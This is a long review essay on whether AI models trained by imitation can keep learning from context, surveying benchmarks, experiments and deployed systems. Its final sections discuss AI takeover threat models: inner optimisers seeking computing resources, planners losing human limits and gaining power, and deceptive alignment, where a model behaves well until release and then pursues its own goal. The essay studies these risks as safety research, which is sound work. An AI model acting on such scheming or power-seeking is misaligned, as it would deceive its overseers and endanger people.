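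Accuracy rose with more examples and usually peaked at 50 to 100. Once there were enough examples, random words worked about as well as real instructions, so the models could pick up a task from examples alone. But the results varied widely between similar tasks. Averaged over the models, the best prompt gave 94% accuracy on finding a fixed pattern in a string and only 63% on checking a maze path, where guessing would give about 50%. The prompt that gave 94% also stated the rule, so that score doesn't measure learning from examples alone.

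Accuracy also fell as the test questions became less like the examples, most steeply when the models reasoned step by step. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning, though not a robust one.

That standard is hard for any learner to meet. In the usual form of the definition, examples and test questions come from the same distribution. De Wynter also tried ordinary methods such as decision trees, and they lost accuracy on all but one task when the questions changed. They beat the language models' average on half of the tasks they were tested on, but they were trained on 2,000 examples. De Wynter did not test reasoning models but expects them to do better.

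### A language from one grammar book

Kalamang is a Papuan language that linguists have only recently documented. In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues published a benchmark in which a model translates between Kalamang and English with a grammar book in its context. Their results suggested that models could learn a language from a linguist's description of it.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues split the 500-page book into its explanations and its translated examples. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google chat model, not a base model. The scores below measure overlap with a correct translation, from 0 to 100.

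| Context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Example sentences with word-by-word glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A few example sentences chosen for each word | 38.9 | 33.4 |

Explanations make up about four-fifths of the book. With the whole book in the prompt, the model scored 0.7 points higher translating into Kalamang and 0.3 points lower translating into English than with the better of the two prompts that had all the translated examples but no explanations. A few well-chosen example sentences beat the whole book by 4.5 points when translating into Kalamang. The explanations helped when the model had nothing else, but Aycock and colleagues found that the scores correlated closely with how many of the test's words appeared in the prompt.

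The model could use grammar for other purposes. It got up to three points better at telling real sentences from scrambled ones when given a list of Kalamang's general features, such as its word order. The book's author also wrote for linguists, not for people learning the language. So the weak effect of the explanations fits only loosely with Byrnes's view that models struggle with new concepts in their context. Most of the concepts in a grammar book were already familiar to the model.

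Two experiments with base models bear more directly on imitation. In the first, Aycock and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, to imitate the book's translations without any rewards. It scored 18.5 when translating into Kalamang with no context. Its score rose substantially, to 28.8, with the glossed sentences in its context, but fell to 10.0 with the explanations instead. The model had already trained on the same glossed sentences, so the gain may have come partly from reminding it of them.

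In the second, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, tested Qwen3-4B-Base and two further-trained versions of it. One version learned to imitate correct translations in other languages, and the other earned a reward for translating them well. The test context held dictionary entries and example sentences, with grammar passages where available. These are the scores for translating out of English, on a similar 100-point scale:

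| Model | Kalamang, no context | Kalamang, with context | Four other languages, no context | Four other languages, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 14.7 | 25.6 | 13.0 | 16.5 |
| Further imitation | 13.6 | 28.6 | 13.6 | 4.4 |
| Reward training | 16.9 | 34.6 | 10.7 | 24.8 |

The base model gained 11 points on Kalamang from its context. This is direct evidence that a model trained only by imitation can use unfamiliar material, though dictionary look-up could account for much of the gain.

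Šnajdr and colleagues conclude that reward training teaches a general skill of using context, while further imitation weakens it. Their data support the first part better than the second. The model trained by further imitation beat the base model on Kalamang, the language most likely to be new to it, but did badly on the other four. (Aycock and colleagues treat Guarani, one of those four, as a language models have already seen.) The comparison may also be uneven, because the imitated answers were translations alone, whereas the rewarded model wrote out its reasoning first. Grammar passages again helped least. Leaving them out lowered the rewarded model's score for translation into Kalamang by 1.5 points, while leaving out the dictionary lowered it by 8.4.

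### Invented laws and hidden patterns

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks that depend on material in 500 contexts. Experts spent an average of 20 hours on each context. The contexts include the laws of a fictional country, the manual for an imaginary drone service, and experimental data. A model without this material solved fewer than 1% of the tasks. With it, ten leading models of late 2025 solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. All ten ran in reasoning mode, and developers usually train reasoning with rewards, so the results provide little evidence about imitation alone.

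The scoring makes the models look weaker than they were. An answer counts only if it meets every requirement, and the average task has 16.6 of them. A model with an independent 92% chance of meeting each requirement would solve about a quarter of the tasks. Formatting errors also appeared in 35% of GPT-5.1's failures. The tasks seem fair, because *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or its context. It also tried twelve methods for helping models with such material, and they did little better than putting everything in the prompt.

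Even so, more than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the context, and a similar share involved misusing the context. The models did about six points worse when they had to discover a law from data or work inside a simulation than when they had to apply rules they had been given. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Dou and colleagues note that the knowledge in these tasks is new but the reasoning is something the model already has. Success would therefore count as task learning under the grades used earlier.

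Learning over a series of problems is closer to what Byrnes has in mind. In one task from *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a model answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and odd price formats. It can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it scores higher if it uses fewer. A model that remembers what it found should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model learned becomes wrong.

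To separate learning from general ability, the benchmark also runs each system with its memory wiped after every question. If $\bar r_{\text{with}}$ and $\bar r_{\text{without}}$ are its average scores with and without memory, its gain is

$$\frac{\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{without}}}$$

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, out of a possible 1, has a gain of 25%.

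Across six kinds of task, the largest gain was 25.4%, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept its own notes, and GPT-5.4 gained 8.6% with a program that maintained a "playbook" of past lessons. The models' notes kept less of the important information than the full history did, which weakens the case that written notes could replace changes to the weights. The models also often kept early wrong conclusions despite feedback. All of them were finished chat models rather than base models.

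The series are fairly short, and the longest has 120 hands of poker, according to Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard. The leaderboard has no entries for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which the company lists on other benchmarks, so 25% may no longer be the best that current models can do.

### Models that stop at a chosen date

Researchers can keep a subject out of a model's training by using only text written before the subject existed. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, which should contain nothing about digital computers. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture on text from the web.

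The researchers then put a few Python functions in the context and asked the models to write new ones, using HumanEval, a standard programming test. They tested pairs of old and modern models trained with increasing amounts of computing power, and gave each model 100 tries at every problem. Because the models had learned by predicting text, this is the closest anyone has come to Byrnes's test, which removes linear algebra from the training data.

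The old models solved some of the problems, but every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to a program in the prompt. One prompt included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that it understood inverse functions, but it had 100 tries, so the edit could also have been luck. Performance improved slowly but steadily with model size, and the modern models did far better throughout.

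This supports Byrnes's claim that a model needs concepts in its weights to use them fluently, but the models trained on old text were unlikely to do well even if he is wrong. Hugging Face lists a context of only 2,048 tokens for a model in the talkie family, enough for a few pages of code but not for a textbook. Poor scans of old books also limited what the models learned. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventionally scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Cleaning the text raised this to about 70%.

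Other models of this kind are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists Ranke-4B, a family with 4 billion weights and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compared how well such models predict text from before and after their cutoffs. Talkie's base version needed 1.14 bits per byte for earlier text and 1.61 for later text, a rise of 41%. The rise for TypewriterLM's base version was 30%. These figures measure how much worse the models predict later text, but not whether they could learn about the later world from their context.

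Later text can also get into the training data. Talkie, for example, has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a small Chinese model whose training text was supposed to end before 1424, but its author found eighteenth-century editorial material in 19% of the documents. The chat version of talkie has a further problem because its training used ratings from one Claude model and conversations with another.

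Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest tests like this but do not report any attempt to run one.

### The same material in context and in weights

Language models often use simple new facts better when they read them in context than when they are trained on them. If Byrnes is right that fluent use of new concepts requires weight changes, training should work better. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences that named a fictional celebrity and then gave a description. The model's accuracy was close to zero when they supplied the description and asked for the name, but almost perfect when they instead put all the sentences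 in the context.

They also built a made-up body of knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for every noun, verb and adjective. Putting the facts in context again worked better for reversing a fact or combining two facts. Neither method did well when the model had learned only which larger category a category belonged to. The in-context tests used the chat version of Gemini, so they aren't direct evidence about imitation.

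Lampinen and colleagues also had a model read the material in context and write down what followed from it. Training on these inferences as well as the original material worked at least as well as providing the material in context, and often better. This is a small example of a language model improving its weights with its own output. Byrnes doubts that this can go far, but his doubt is about useful new concepts, and these inferences only stated what the original facts implied.

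Other comparisons favour training. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) taught models artificial languages defined by formal rules. Training on example strings worked better than giving them in context when the test strings were similar to the examples, and the two methods worked equally well on less similar strings. Results from in-context learning varied much more between models. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* found that pretrained models hold on to their earlier expectations more strongly when they learn from context. That would be a handicap with material that contradicts what they know.

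The two kinds of learning can also interfere with each other. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and two Llama base models on tasks such as translation, using only correct answers and no rewards. After ordinary training, the models were worse at using a closely related example in their context than they had been before. Adding randomly chosen examples to the training prompts made this worse, because those examples rarely helped and the models learned to ignore them. Training with a mixture of related and unrelated examples preserved the ability. Small networks lose in-context learning in much the same way when remembering answers is enough to lower their loss.

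A continual learner also has to remember what it learned earlier. In *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models several tasks in turn within one context. Each task was a Markov chain, a sequence in which the chances for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Up to a point, some models remembered a task better when its examples were spread out among those of other tasks, just as people remember more when they space out their study. Transformers retained more than Mamba and RWKV, two architectures with fixed-size memory. These results concern how long a model remembers simple patterns, and none of the tasks builds on another.

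### What a convincing test would need

A test of open-ended learning by imitation should use a base model and a subject shown to be missing from its training text. Models trained only on text from before a certain date are a good starting point if researchers check that no later text leaked in. Running the model without the context would show how much it can guess. As Asawa and colleagues require for their tasks, the model should start well below the maximum score, later problems should share a hidden structure with earlier ones, and feedback should help the model find that structure.

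The material also has to build on itself. Suppose a frozen model works through a course in linear algebra, doing exercises with feedback and keeping notes. A second copy gets the same definitions but skips the exercises in the first nine chapters. If the first copy needs fewer exercises to master chapter ten, its earlier work has made it a better learner of the subject. Comparing the first copy with one that has no memory wouldn't be enough, because just remembering the definitions would also help.

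Researchers should then leave an important idea out of the course. They could remove eigenvectors and everything that depends on them, and set problems that become much easier for anyone who invents the idea. A model that invented eigenvectors and used them to reach further results would be doing what Byrnes says frozen imitators can't do.

The test would have to run long enough to show whether progress levels off, with room for hundreds of thousands of tokens of work. A copy that keeps updating its weights on the same experience would show how much the frozen model loses by not updating its own. The researchers would also need an otherwise identical model that learned linear algebra in training. If that model can't solve the problems either, the frozen model is too small, and its failure isn't evidence about whether it can learn from context.

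## What deployed systems show

No deployed chatbot or coding agent has gone through such a test. These systems do much harder work than the models in these experiments, but their developers combine several kinds of training, so a success is rarely enough to tell which kind of training produced the ability.

### Which stage supplies the ability

A chatbot begins as a base model that predicts text. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes how developers often train this model further to predict selected text, then use supervised fine-tuning on good answers, then reinforcement learning from several kinds of reward. Every stage before the reinforcement learning is imitation. Once the model is in use, the software around it gives it notes, search results and tools.

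Byrnes thinks imitation supplies most of the ability, though he doesn't define "most". In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he points out that companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data. They need the data, but they would need it just as much even if pretraining only gave reinforcement learning a starting point. A network with random weights would never write a correct proof by chance, so it would never earn a reward for one.

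Better support comes from giving models many attempts. Suppose a base model solves a problem on 2% of its attempts, and reward training raises this to 60%. On a single attempt, reward training seems to have created the ability. But over 100 attempts, the base model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so it could already solve the problem. This pattern underlies the finding, mentioned at the start, that later stages mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try.

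In a long task, though, reliability may matter most. If a job has 100 steps and each must succeed, a model that gets 95% of steps right finishes about 0.6% of jobs, while one that gets 99.5% right finishes 61%. Reward training could therefore make a useless agent useful even if it only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do.

The pace of progress also points to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily reward correct ones. Progress on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools and has not been a focus of reward training, did not accelerate in the same way. Epoch AI cautions that it had only about a year of earlier data for that test.

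Controlled comparisons would answer the question better than deployed systems can. In the Kalamang experiments by Šnajdr and colleagues, a base model already benefited from its context and benefited more after reward training, but the experiments covered only one small model and one skill.

Because of this confound, a deployed system's success can count against Byrnes's claim about meta-learning but not his claim about imitation. A failure is more informative, because if a model can't do something even after training with both imitation and rewards and being given tools, imitation alone probably wouldn't have been enough either.

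### The unit distance problem

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if we choose the unit carefully. On a large grid of whole-number points, each point has four neighbours at distance 1. It has 12 at distance 5, because 25 is 5² + 0² and also 3² + 4². At distance √1105 it has 32, because 1105 is a sum of two squares in four different ways. We can shrink the grid until the chosen distance is one unit. Each pair involves two points, so these choices give about $2n$, $6n$ and $16n$ pairs.

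Erdős obtained about $n^{1+c/\log\log n}$ pairs, for some constant $c$, by choosing better distances as the grid grows. This count grows slightly faster than $n$. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with more pairs than his predicted limit.

*OpenAI模型推翻80年的数学经典猜想，引发学界震动* (南, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture, and that even an abridged version of its reasoning runs to more than 75,000 words. Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers said he would have recommended the resulting paper to a leading journal without hesitation. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems and had criticised OpenAI's earlier claims about them, credited the model for persisting with ideas that people would have judged not worth more time. He added that human researchers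 had taken part throughout.

The result was new, and the method was a new combination because the model applied algebraic number theory to a problem in discrete geometry. The two fields are a little closer than OpenAI's researchers suggested when they compared them to marathon running and pole vaulting. The grid construction already depends on sums of two squares, a classic topic in number theory. The model took this existing connection much further than anyone had.

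Neither Gowers nor Bloom credits the model with a new concept in these remarks. Someone would have to trace each idea in the proof back to the literature to know whether it contains a new concept. *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* (Hulick, 2026) lists crediting ideas among the norms that the result challenges.

The proof also gives little evidence of long-run learning. At a typical rate of four tokens for every three words, 75,000 words is about 100,000 tokens, which fits in one context window. The model could have found the proof using what it had learned in training and the record of its failed attempts in that window.

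### The Jacobian conjecture

The second case concerns maps made of polynomials. Take the map that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2,\ y)$. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches area near each point, is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2y \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = 1$$

The determinant is the same everywhere, and the polynomial map that sends $(u, v)$ to $(u - v^2,\ v)$ undoes this one. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether every polynomial map with a constant, nonzero determinant has a polynomial inverse. Such a map is always reversible close to any given point, and the Jacobian conjecture says that it is also reversible as a whole.

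By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A three-dimensional example is enough for all higher dimensions, because we can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. The counterexample doesn't settle the two-dimensional case.

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the example is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would be very unlikely to find it. One can check a proposed map with routine algebra, by computing the determinant and showing that two different points go to the same place. Three polynomials of degree 7 in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, a brute-force search would have about $10^{172}$ maps to try.

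Something must therefore have guided the search. The counterexample is a new result, and finding it may have required a new method. But it uses only polynomials and determinants, which were already in the problem, and the finished formula doesn't show whether the model also needed a new concept to find it.

### Combinations and concepts

Byrnes says language models can do more than repeat their training data. They can combine known concepts in new ways, just as a person can imagine a pink fuzzy microphone falling from a helicopter into a stadium full of bunnies. But he thinks they are bad at inventing new concepts and building on them. He wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree, but that was in March 2026, before either of these results.

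Both results fit his distinction, but it is harder to apply than it sounds because most mathematical concepts are combinations of earlier ones. Anyone who knows what vectors and matrices are can follow the definition of an eigenvector, but eigenvectors became important because people kept using them to solve other problems. A fair test is whether a model introduces an idea in one proof and then relies on it in others. A single result can't show this, however hard the problem was.

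Humans also chose both questions. Lampinen points out in his essay that a model might reach new insights without being good at continual learning, because pretraining has already given it so much to work with. These achievements still show that a model trained largely on human text can go beyond what people have already worked out.

### Tasks that take people a day

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers time people on each task, have the AI agent attempt it several times, and fit a curve that gives the chance of success for tasks of each length. A common form of this curve is

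$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off. The agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length $h$, which is its 50% time horizon. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. An earlier essay, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated growth before 2024 at about threefold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's figures have not shown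 that slowdown.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied METR's assumptions about how long tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which makes the recent growth more impressive than the earlier growth.

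People often learn a lot in 27 hours of work, so a model that does the same job might seem to have learned too. One of Byrnes's readers made this argument about 8-hour tasks. The reader said the case against imitating a learner would have seemed just as strong ten years ago against imitating a programmer who figures out an unfamiliar codebase.

Byrnes replied that the model doesn't need to learn what the programmer learns. One collection of training text contains about 2 billion lines of code. A person reading one line every 1.6 seconds, without sleeping, would take 100 years to finish it. He thinks someone who had read all that code could do METR's 8-hour tasks without learning anything new.

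The design of METR's tasks largely supports Byrnes. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions, and METR compares the agent to a new hire or freelance contractor who knows little about the project. Real work usually draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the code. A horizon of 27 hours therefore does not measure most of what a newcomer would learn over years on a project, which is the kind of learning Byrnes has in mind.

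But "without learning anything new" is too strong. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. To do this, an agent must learn from its context. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, also attributes much of the growth to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Adapting to a mistake within a task can be task learning, though building a new field would require far more.

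### What would count against Byrnes's reply

Byrnes's reply could become impossible to refute if people decide, after a model completes a task, that the task needed no learning. A fair test has to establish in advance that a task requires learning. Suppose an experienced employee can fix a certain kind of fault in 2 hours, while an equally skilled newcomer needs 10. The 8-hour gap measures what the experienced employee has learned on the job. Researchers could give an agent with frozen weights a month of other work on the same project, then compare it with a fresh copy that gets the code and documents but not the agent's history. If the experienced agent closed most of the gap on faults it had never seen, Byrnes's reply would be wrong about learning on that scale. The project would need to be private, so that neither copy could have been trained on it.

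Existing measurements of office work are less exact, but they suggest the gap is large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's tasks with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

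Models also did worse on METR tasks that required judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Byrnes would expect all this, since he thinks models fail when a job depends on many interrelated details that aren't on the internet. But a model may instead fail because nobody put what its colleagues know in the context. Developers also find it harder to reward good judgment than correct code, so weak judgment may come from a lack of training rather than a limit on frozen models. If so, longer training runs with rewards could improve it. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that longer runs put more pressure on a model to learn things partway through.

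### Written memory

Most products carry information from one conversation to the next by saving text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to a patient who can't form new memories and relies on a diary. Chatbots summarise past conversations in a profile of the user and add it to the next conversation. Coding agents read a file of project instructions at the start of each session. Other systems search a store of documents and add relevant passages to the context.

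When a long job fills the context, compaction replaces the record with a summary, which can reduce hours of work to a few thousand tokens. At 17 bits per token, a 4,000-token summary holds at most 68,000 bits, less than 1% of the size of the 2013 Atari network's weights. That is plenty for a list of decisions and file changes. Another method, Context-Folding, trains the agent to open a separate branch for each subtask and keep only a short summary of the result. This shrinks the active context to about a tenth of its size.

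Saving a note involves no training, though a model may have learned to write useful notes from examples, rewards or both. The popularity of notes shows that contexts end and that long ones are expensive, but not that a model learns badly from a context while it lasts. *Continual Learning Bench* provides more relevant evidence, because it found that the same model gained less from its own notes than from its full history.

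### Moving context into weights

Developers can also train the model on what it learned from a context. In context distillation, the model with the context acts as the demonstrator, and the same model without it is the imitator. If $c$ is the context, $x$ a question and $y$ an answer, training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y p(y \mid c, x)\,\ln\frac{p(y \mid c, x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}\right]$$

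until the model answers without the context much as it did with it. This is imitation learning, but it produces a lasting change in the weights. It can only transfer what the model understood from the context in the first place, so if Byrnes is right about new concepts, distillation will preserve the model's confusion too.

Ordinary distillation needs a round of training for each context. Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI released in February 2026, trains a second network to produce the weight change directly from a document. The change is a low-rank adapter, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 has about 65,500 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. The system still learns by imitation, because the adapter is meant to reproduce the effect of having the document in context.

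Byrnes called Doc-to-LoRA a cool idea but said it wasn't "real" continual learning. A reader then asked whether his view would change with much larger adapters, or with a network trained on the learning of 10,000 deep Q networks across thousands of games, which would then generate such updates one after another. Liang and Lai's transformer already does something similar for a simple learner, but its concepts never change.

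SEAL, a method from MIT, combines imitation with reinforcement. The model writes its own training examples and updates its weights by learning to predict them. The model is then rewarded for the examples that improved its performance. SEAL therefore counts as a continual learner by Byrnes's definition, but it is unclear whether the model can write examples that contain more than it already understood.

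### Memories that train themselves

Titans, one of two designs from Google researchers that build the weight updates into the model, has a small memory network whose weights change while the model processes its input. When the input differs from what the memory predicts, the memory takes a small gradient step to associate a stored key with a value. Ordinary training beforehand sets how quickly the memory learns and forgets, which resembles Wyeth's proposal for choosing a learner from a family.

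On BABILong, which requires a model to combine facts scattered through a very long text, a fine-tuned Titans model was more than 90% accurate at a million tokens. Its successor, Hope, which updates different layers at different speeds, reached the same level at 10 million. These were small models, with at most 760 million weights for Titans and 1.3 billion for models built fully on Hope.

A translation experiment gives the clearest evidence that in-context learning can be insufficient. With ordinary in-context learning, a model that studied Manchu and then Kalamang lost much of its Manchu. With three levels of updating memory, it did nearly as well as a model that had studied only one language. Weight updates therefore helped a model of that size retain what it had learned when context alone did not. People had already described both languages, so the experiment doesn't test whether updating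 weights leads to new concepts.

### Retraining on records of use

Developers can collect records of thousands of conversations and train the next version of a model on them. The company behind the coding tool Cursor has used reinforcement learning on records from its users to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. Other developers wait for the next major training run. One of Byrnes's readers estimated that a teacher says about 10 million tokens in a year. A model with that much context could learn on the job for a few months, and its successes would then go into its successor's training data.

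Another reader suggested treating the whole series of models as the learner. ChatGPT as a product has learned from users' ratings and complaints, even though each version was frozen. Some of that learning is imitation of better answers, some is reinforcement, and much of it is developers' decisions.

Retraining used to damage a network's earlier skills badly. Lampinen argues that size and pretraining have greatly reduced the problem, since models could not otherwise go through so many stages of training. He thinks that notes, retrieval and distillation together might be enough for continual learning, and that cost often limits their use more than weaknesses in the methods do. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, written in early 2026, reports that no frontier model updated its weights while in use. One reason it gives is that providers save money by running many users' requests through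 the same weights at once, which they could not do if each user had separate weights.

None of these loops is closed in Byrnes's sense, because users bring new problems, programs check the answers, and developers decide what to keep. The loops' success so far is evidence that retraining works with a steady supply of outside information, but it does not show what a sealed group of models could discover.

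## Whether a learner acquired by imitation would be safe

Some safety researchers favour imitation because it trains a model towards ordinary human behaviour. The imitation loss penalises any departure from what people did, whereas training by reward favours whatever earns the most reward, even if no person would do it. But a model that keeps learning after training may still depart from human behaviour, so its safety depends partly on how much of people's ability to learn it has copied.

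### The argument from resemblance

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of humans would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained that much control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An AI that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, which an advanced imitator should not be. Cohen and Hutter want regulators to restrict reinforcement learners that plan over the long term, without putting heavy burdens on imitators.

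The claim is narrow. Some people commit fraud or build bombs, and a good imitation of such a person would be dangerous too.

A low imitation loss doesn't rule out rare disasters. If a person would never take a certain harmful action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million, this adds a millionth of a nat to the loss on each prediction. Yet over a million decisions, the chance of at least one such action is 63%. Taking over the world, by contrast, requires a long series of well-chosen actions. If it took 100 independent actions in a row, each with a probability of one in a million, the probability would be $10^{-600}$. A takeover would therefore need a common cause for the actions, such as a planner inside the imitator.

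One critic agreed that imitators are probably safe but thought the argument for it was weak. The critic said that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so we can't learn from history what a person with that ability would do. Another reader replied that people usually gain power gradually and care less about getting more once they are rich, and that a good imitator would behave the same way. The critic answered that many people would take enormous wealth if they could, and that imitators are safe only because they won't be powerful enough.

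The critic is right about control. The claim that few people would accept extinction is stronger, because it is about what people want. But it is a guess about people in a position nobody has been in, and even if it is true, a tyranny that kept everyone alive would still be possible.

### Choosing what to think about

Several of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer involve an inner optimiser, a part of the trained network that itself searches for actions that serve some goal. The attention director argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which argues that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think.

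The same could be true of an imitator. To predict what a programmer will type next, it may have to choose which parts of a long file to examine. The part of the network that makes this choice, the attention director, does so to make the prediction accurate. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so the attention director might try to take control of the world's computers.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the director would first need to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Two models fit its experience. In the small model, a choice changes only what the network examines and how accurate the prediction is. In the large model, the choice is also an event in a computer on Earth that could affect people and machines. Both models fit the past equally well, because engineers build computers so that a calculation affects nothing outside the computer until it produces an output.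 If the large model takes 50 more bits to describe, a simplicity prior gives it about $10^{15}$ times less weight, and past results don't change that ratio.

An imitator of humans already has to know a lot about Earth, but Cohen and Hutter argue that the large model also needs a rule for changing the state of one particular computer to match each choice the director imagines. To compare its options, the director has to work out what would follow from choices it won't make, and a description of Earth includes only the choices it does make.

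This reply is convincing for a part of the network that works within a single prediction. It is less convincing for an imitator that acts for a long time and learns from the results, because its outputs then affect what it reads next. For example, an imitator that finds the better lever does so by using the payouts from its own pulls. Its experience would no longer fit a model in which its choices have no outside effects, although that doesn't give it a reason to seize computers.

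### Planning without human limits

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that a flexible model that imitates people should learn something close to their planning process, but might miss one of the limits on it, such as how far ahead they look.

Suppose a person never looks more than 40 days ahead. One job pays 1 unit a day from the start, while another pays nothing for 30 days and then 3 units a day. If the jobs last 40 days, the first pays 40 units and the second pays 30, so the person and a planner with no limit would both take the first. If the jobs last 100 days, the person still compares only the first 40 days and takes the first job, but the unlimited planner compares 100 units with 210 and takes the second. Records of 40-day jobs can't show whether a planner has the 40-day limit, and the unlimited planner is simpler to describe because its description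 leaves out the number 40.

A planner with no limits might first try to gain power. Cohen and Hutter call this the simplicity of optimality argument, because the best way to do something is often simpler to describe than the human way.

They reply that the imitator has to fit its whole training record, which is full of people failing to act like unlimited planners. For example, people spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure a paper was good. An imitator could model people as planning optimally in a few special situations and like humans everywhere else, but that would be more complicated than modelling them as always planning like humans. And if a small change would make a planner fit the record better, training will probably make that change.

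In an online discussion, Krueger called a similar reply "a very good argument" but worried that a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits, which would make it dangerous in between. Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments make this order plausible, since their small transformers adopted simple general rules before more complicated ones that fit the data better. But a network in training usually has no way to act on the world, so the danger comes mainly from stopping training too soon.

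The record is strong evidence against a planner that would seize power at the first opportunity, but weaker evidence against one whose limits are slightly too loose in situations that people rarely face. The longer a learner runs, the more of these situations it is likely to meet. Krueger suggested choosing a type of model that can't plan in this way, but such a model might also be unable to imitate how people learn.

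### Deceptive alignment

Cohen and Hutter adapt another argument from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Suppose an inner optimiser has its own goal and understands that it is in training. If it pursued the goal now, training would change its weights. It therefore imitates humans accurately until the developers release the model, then acts on its goal. Until then, its training loss is the same as an honest imitator's. The examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learners, but Hubinger thinks the argument applies to any kind of training.

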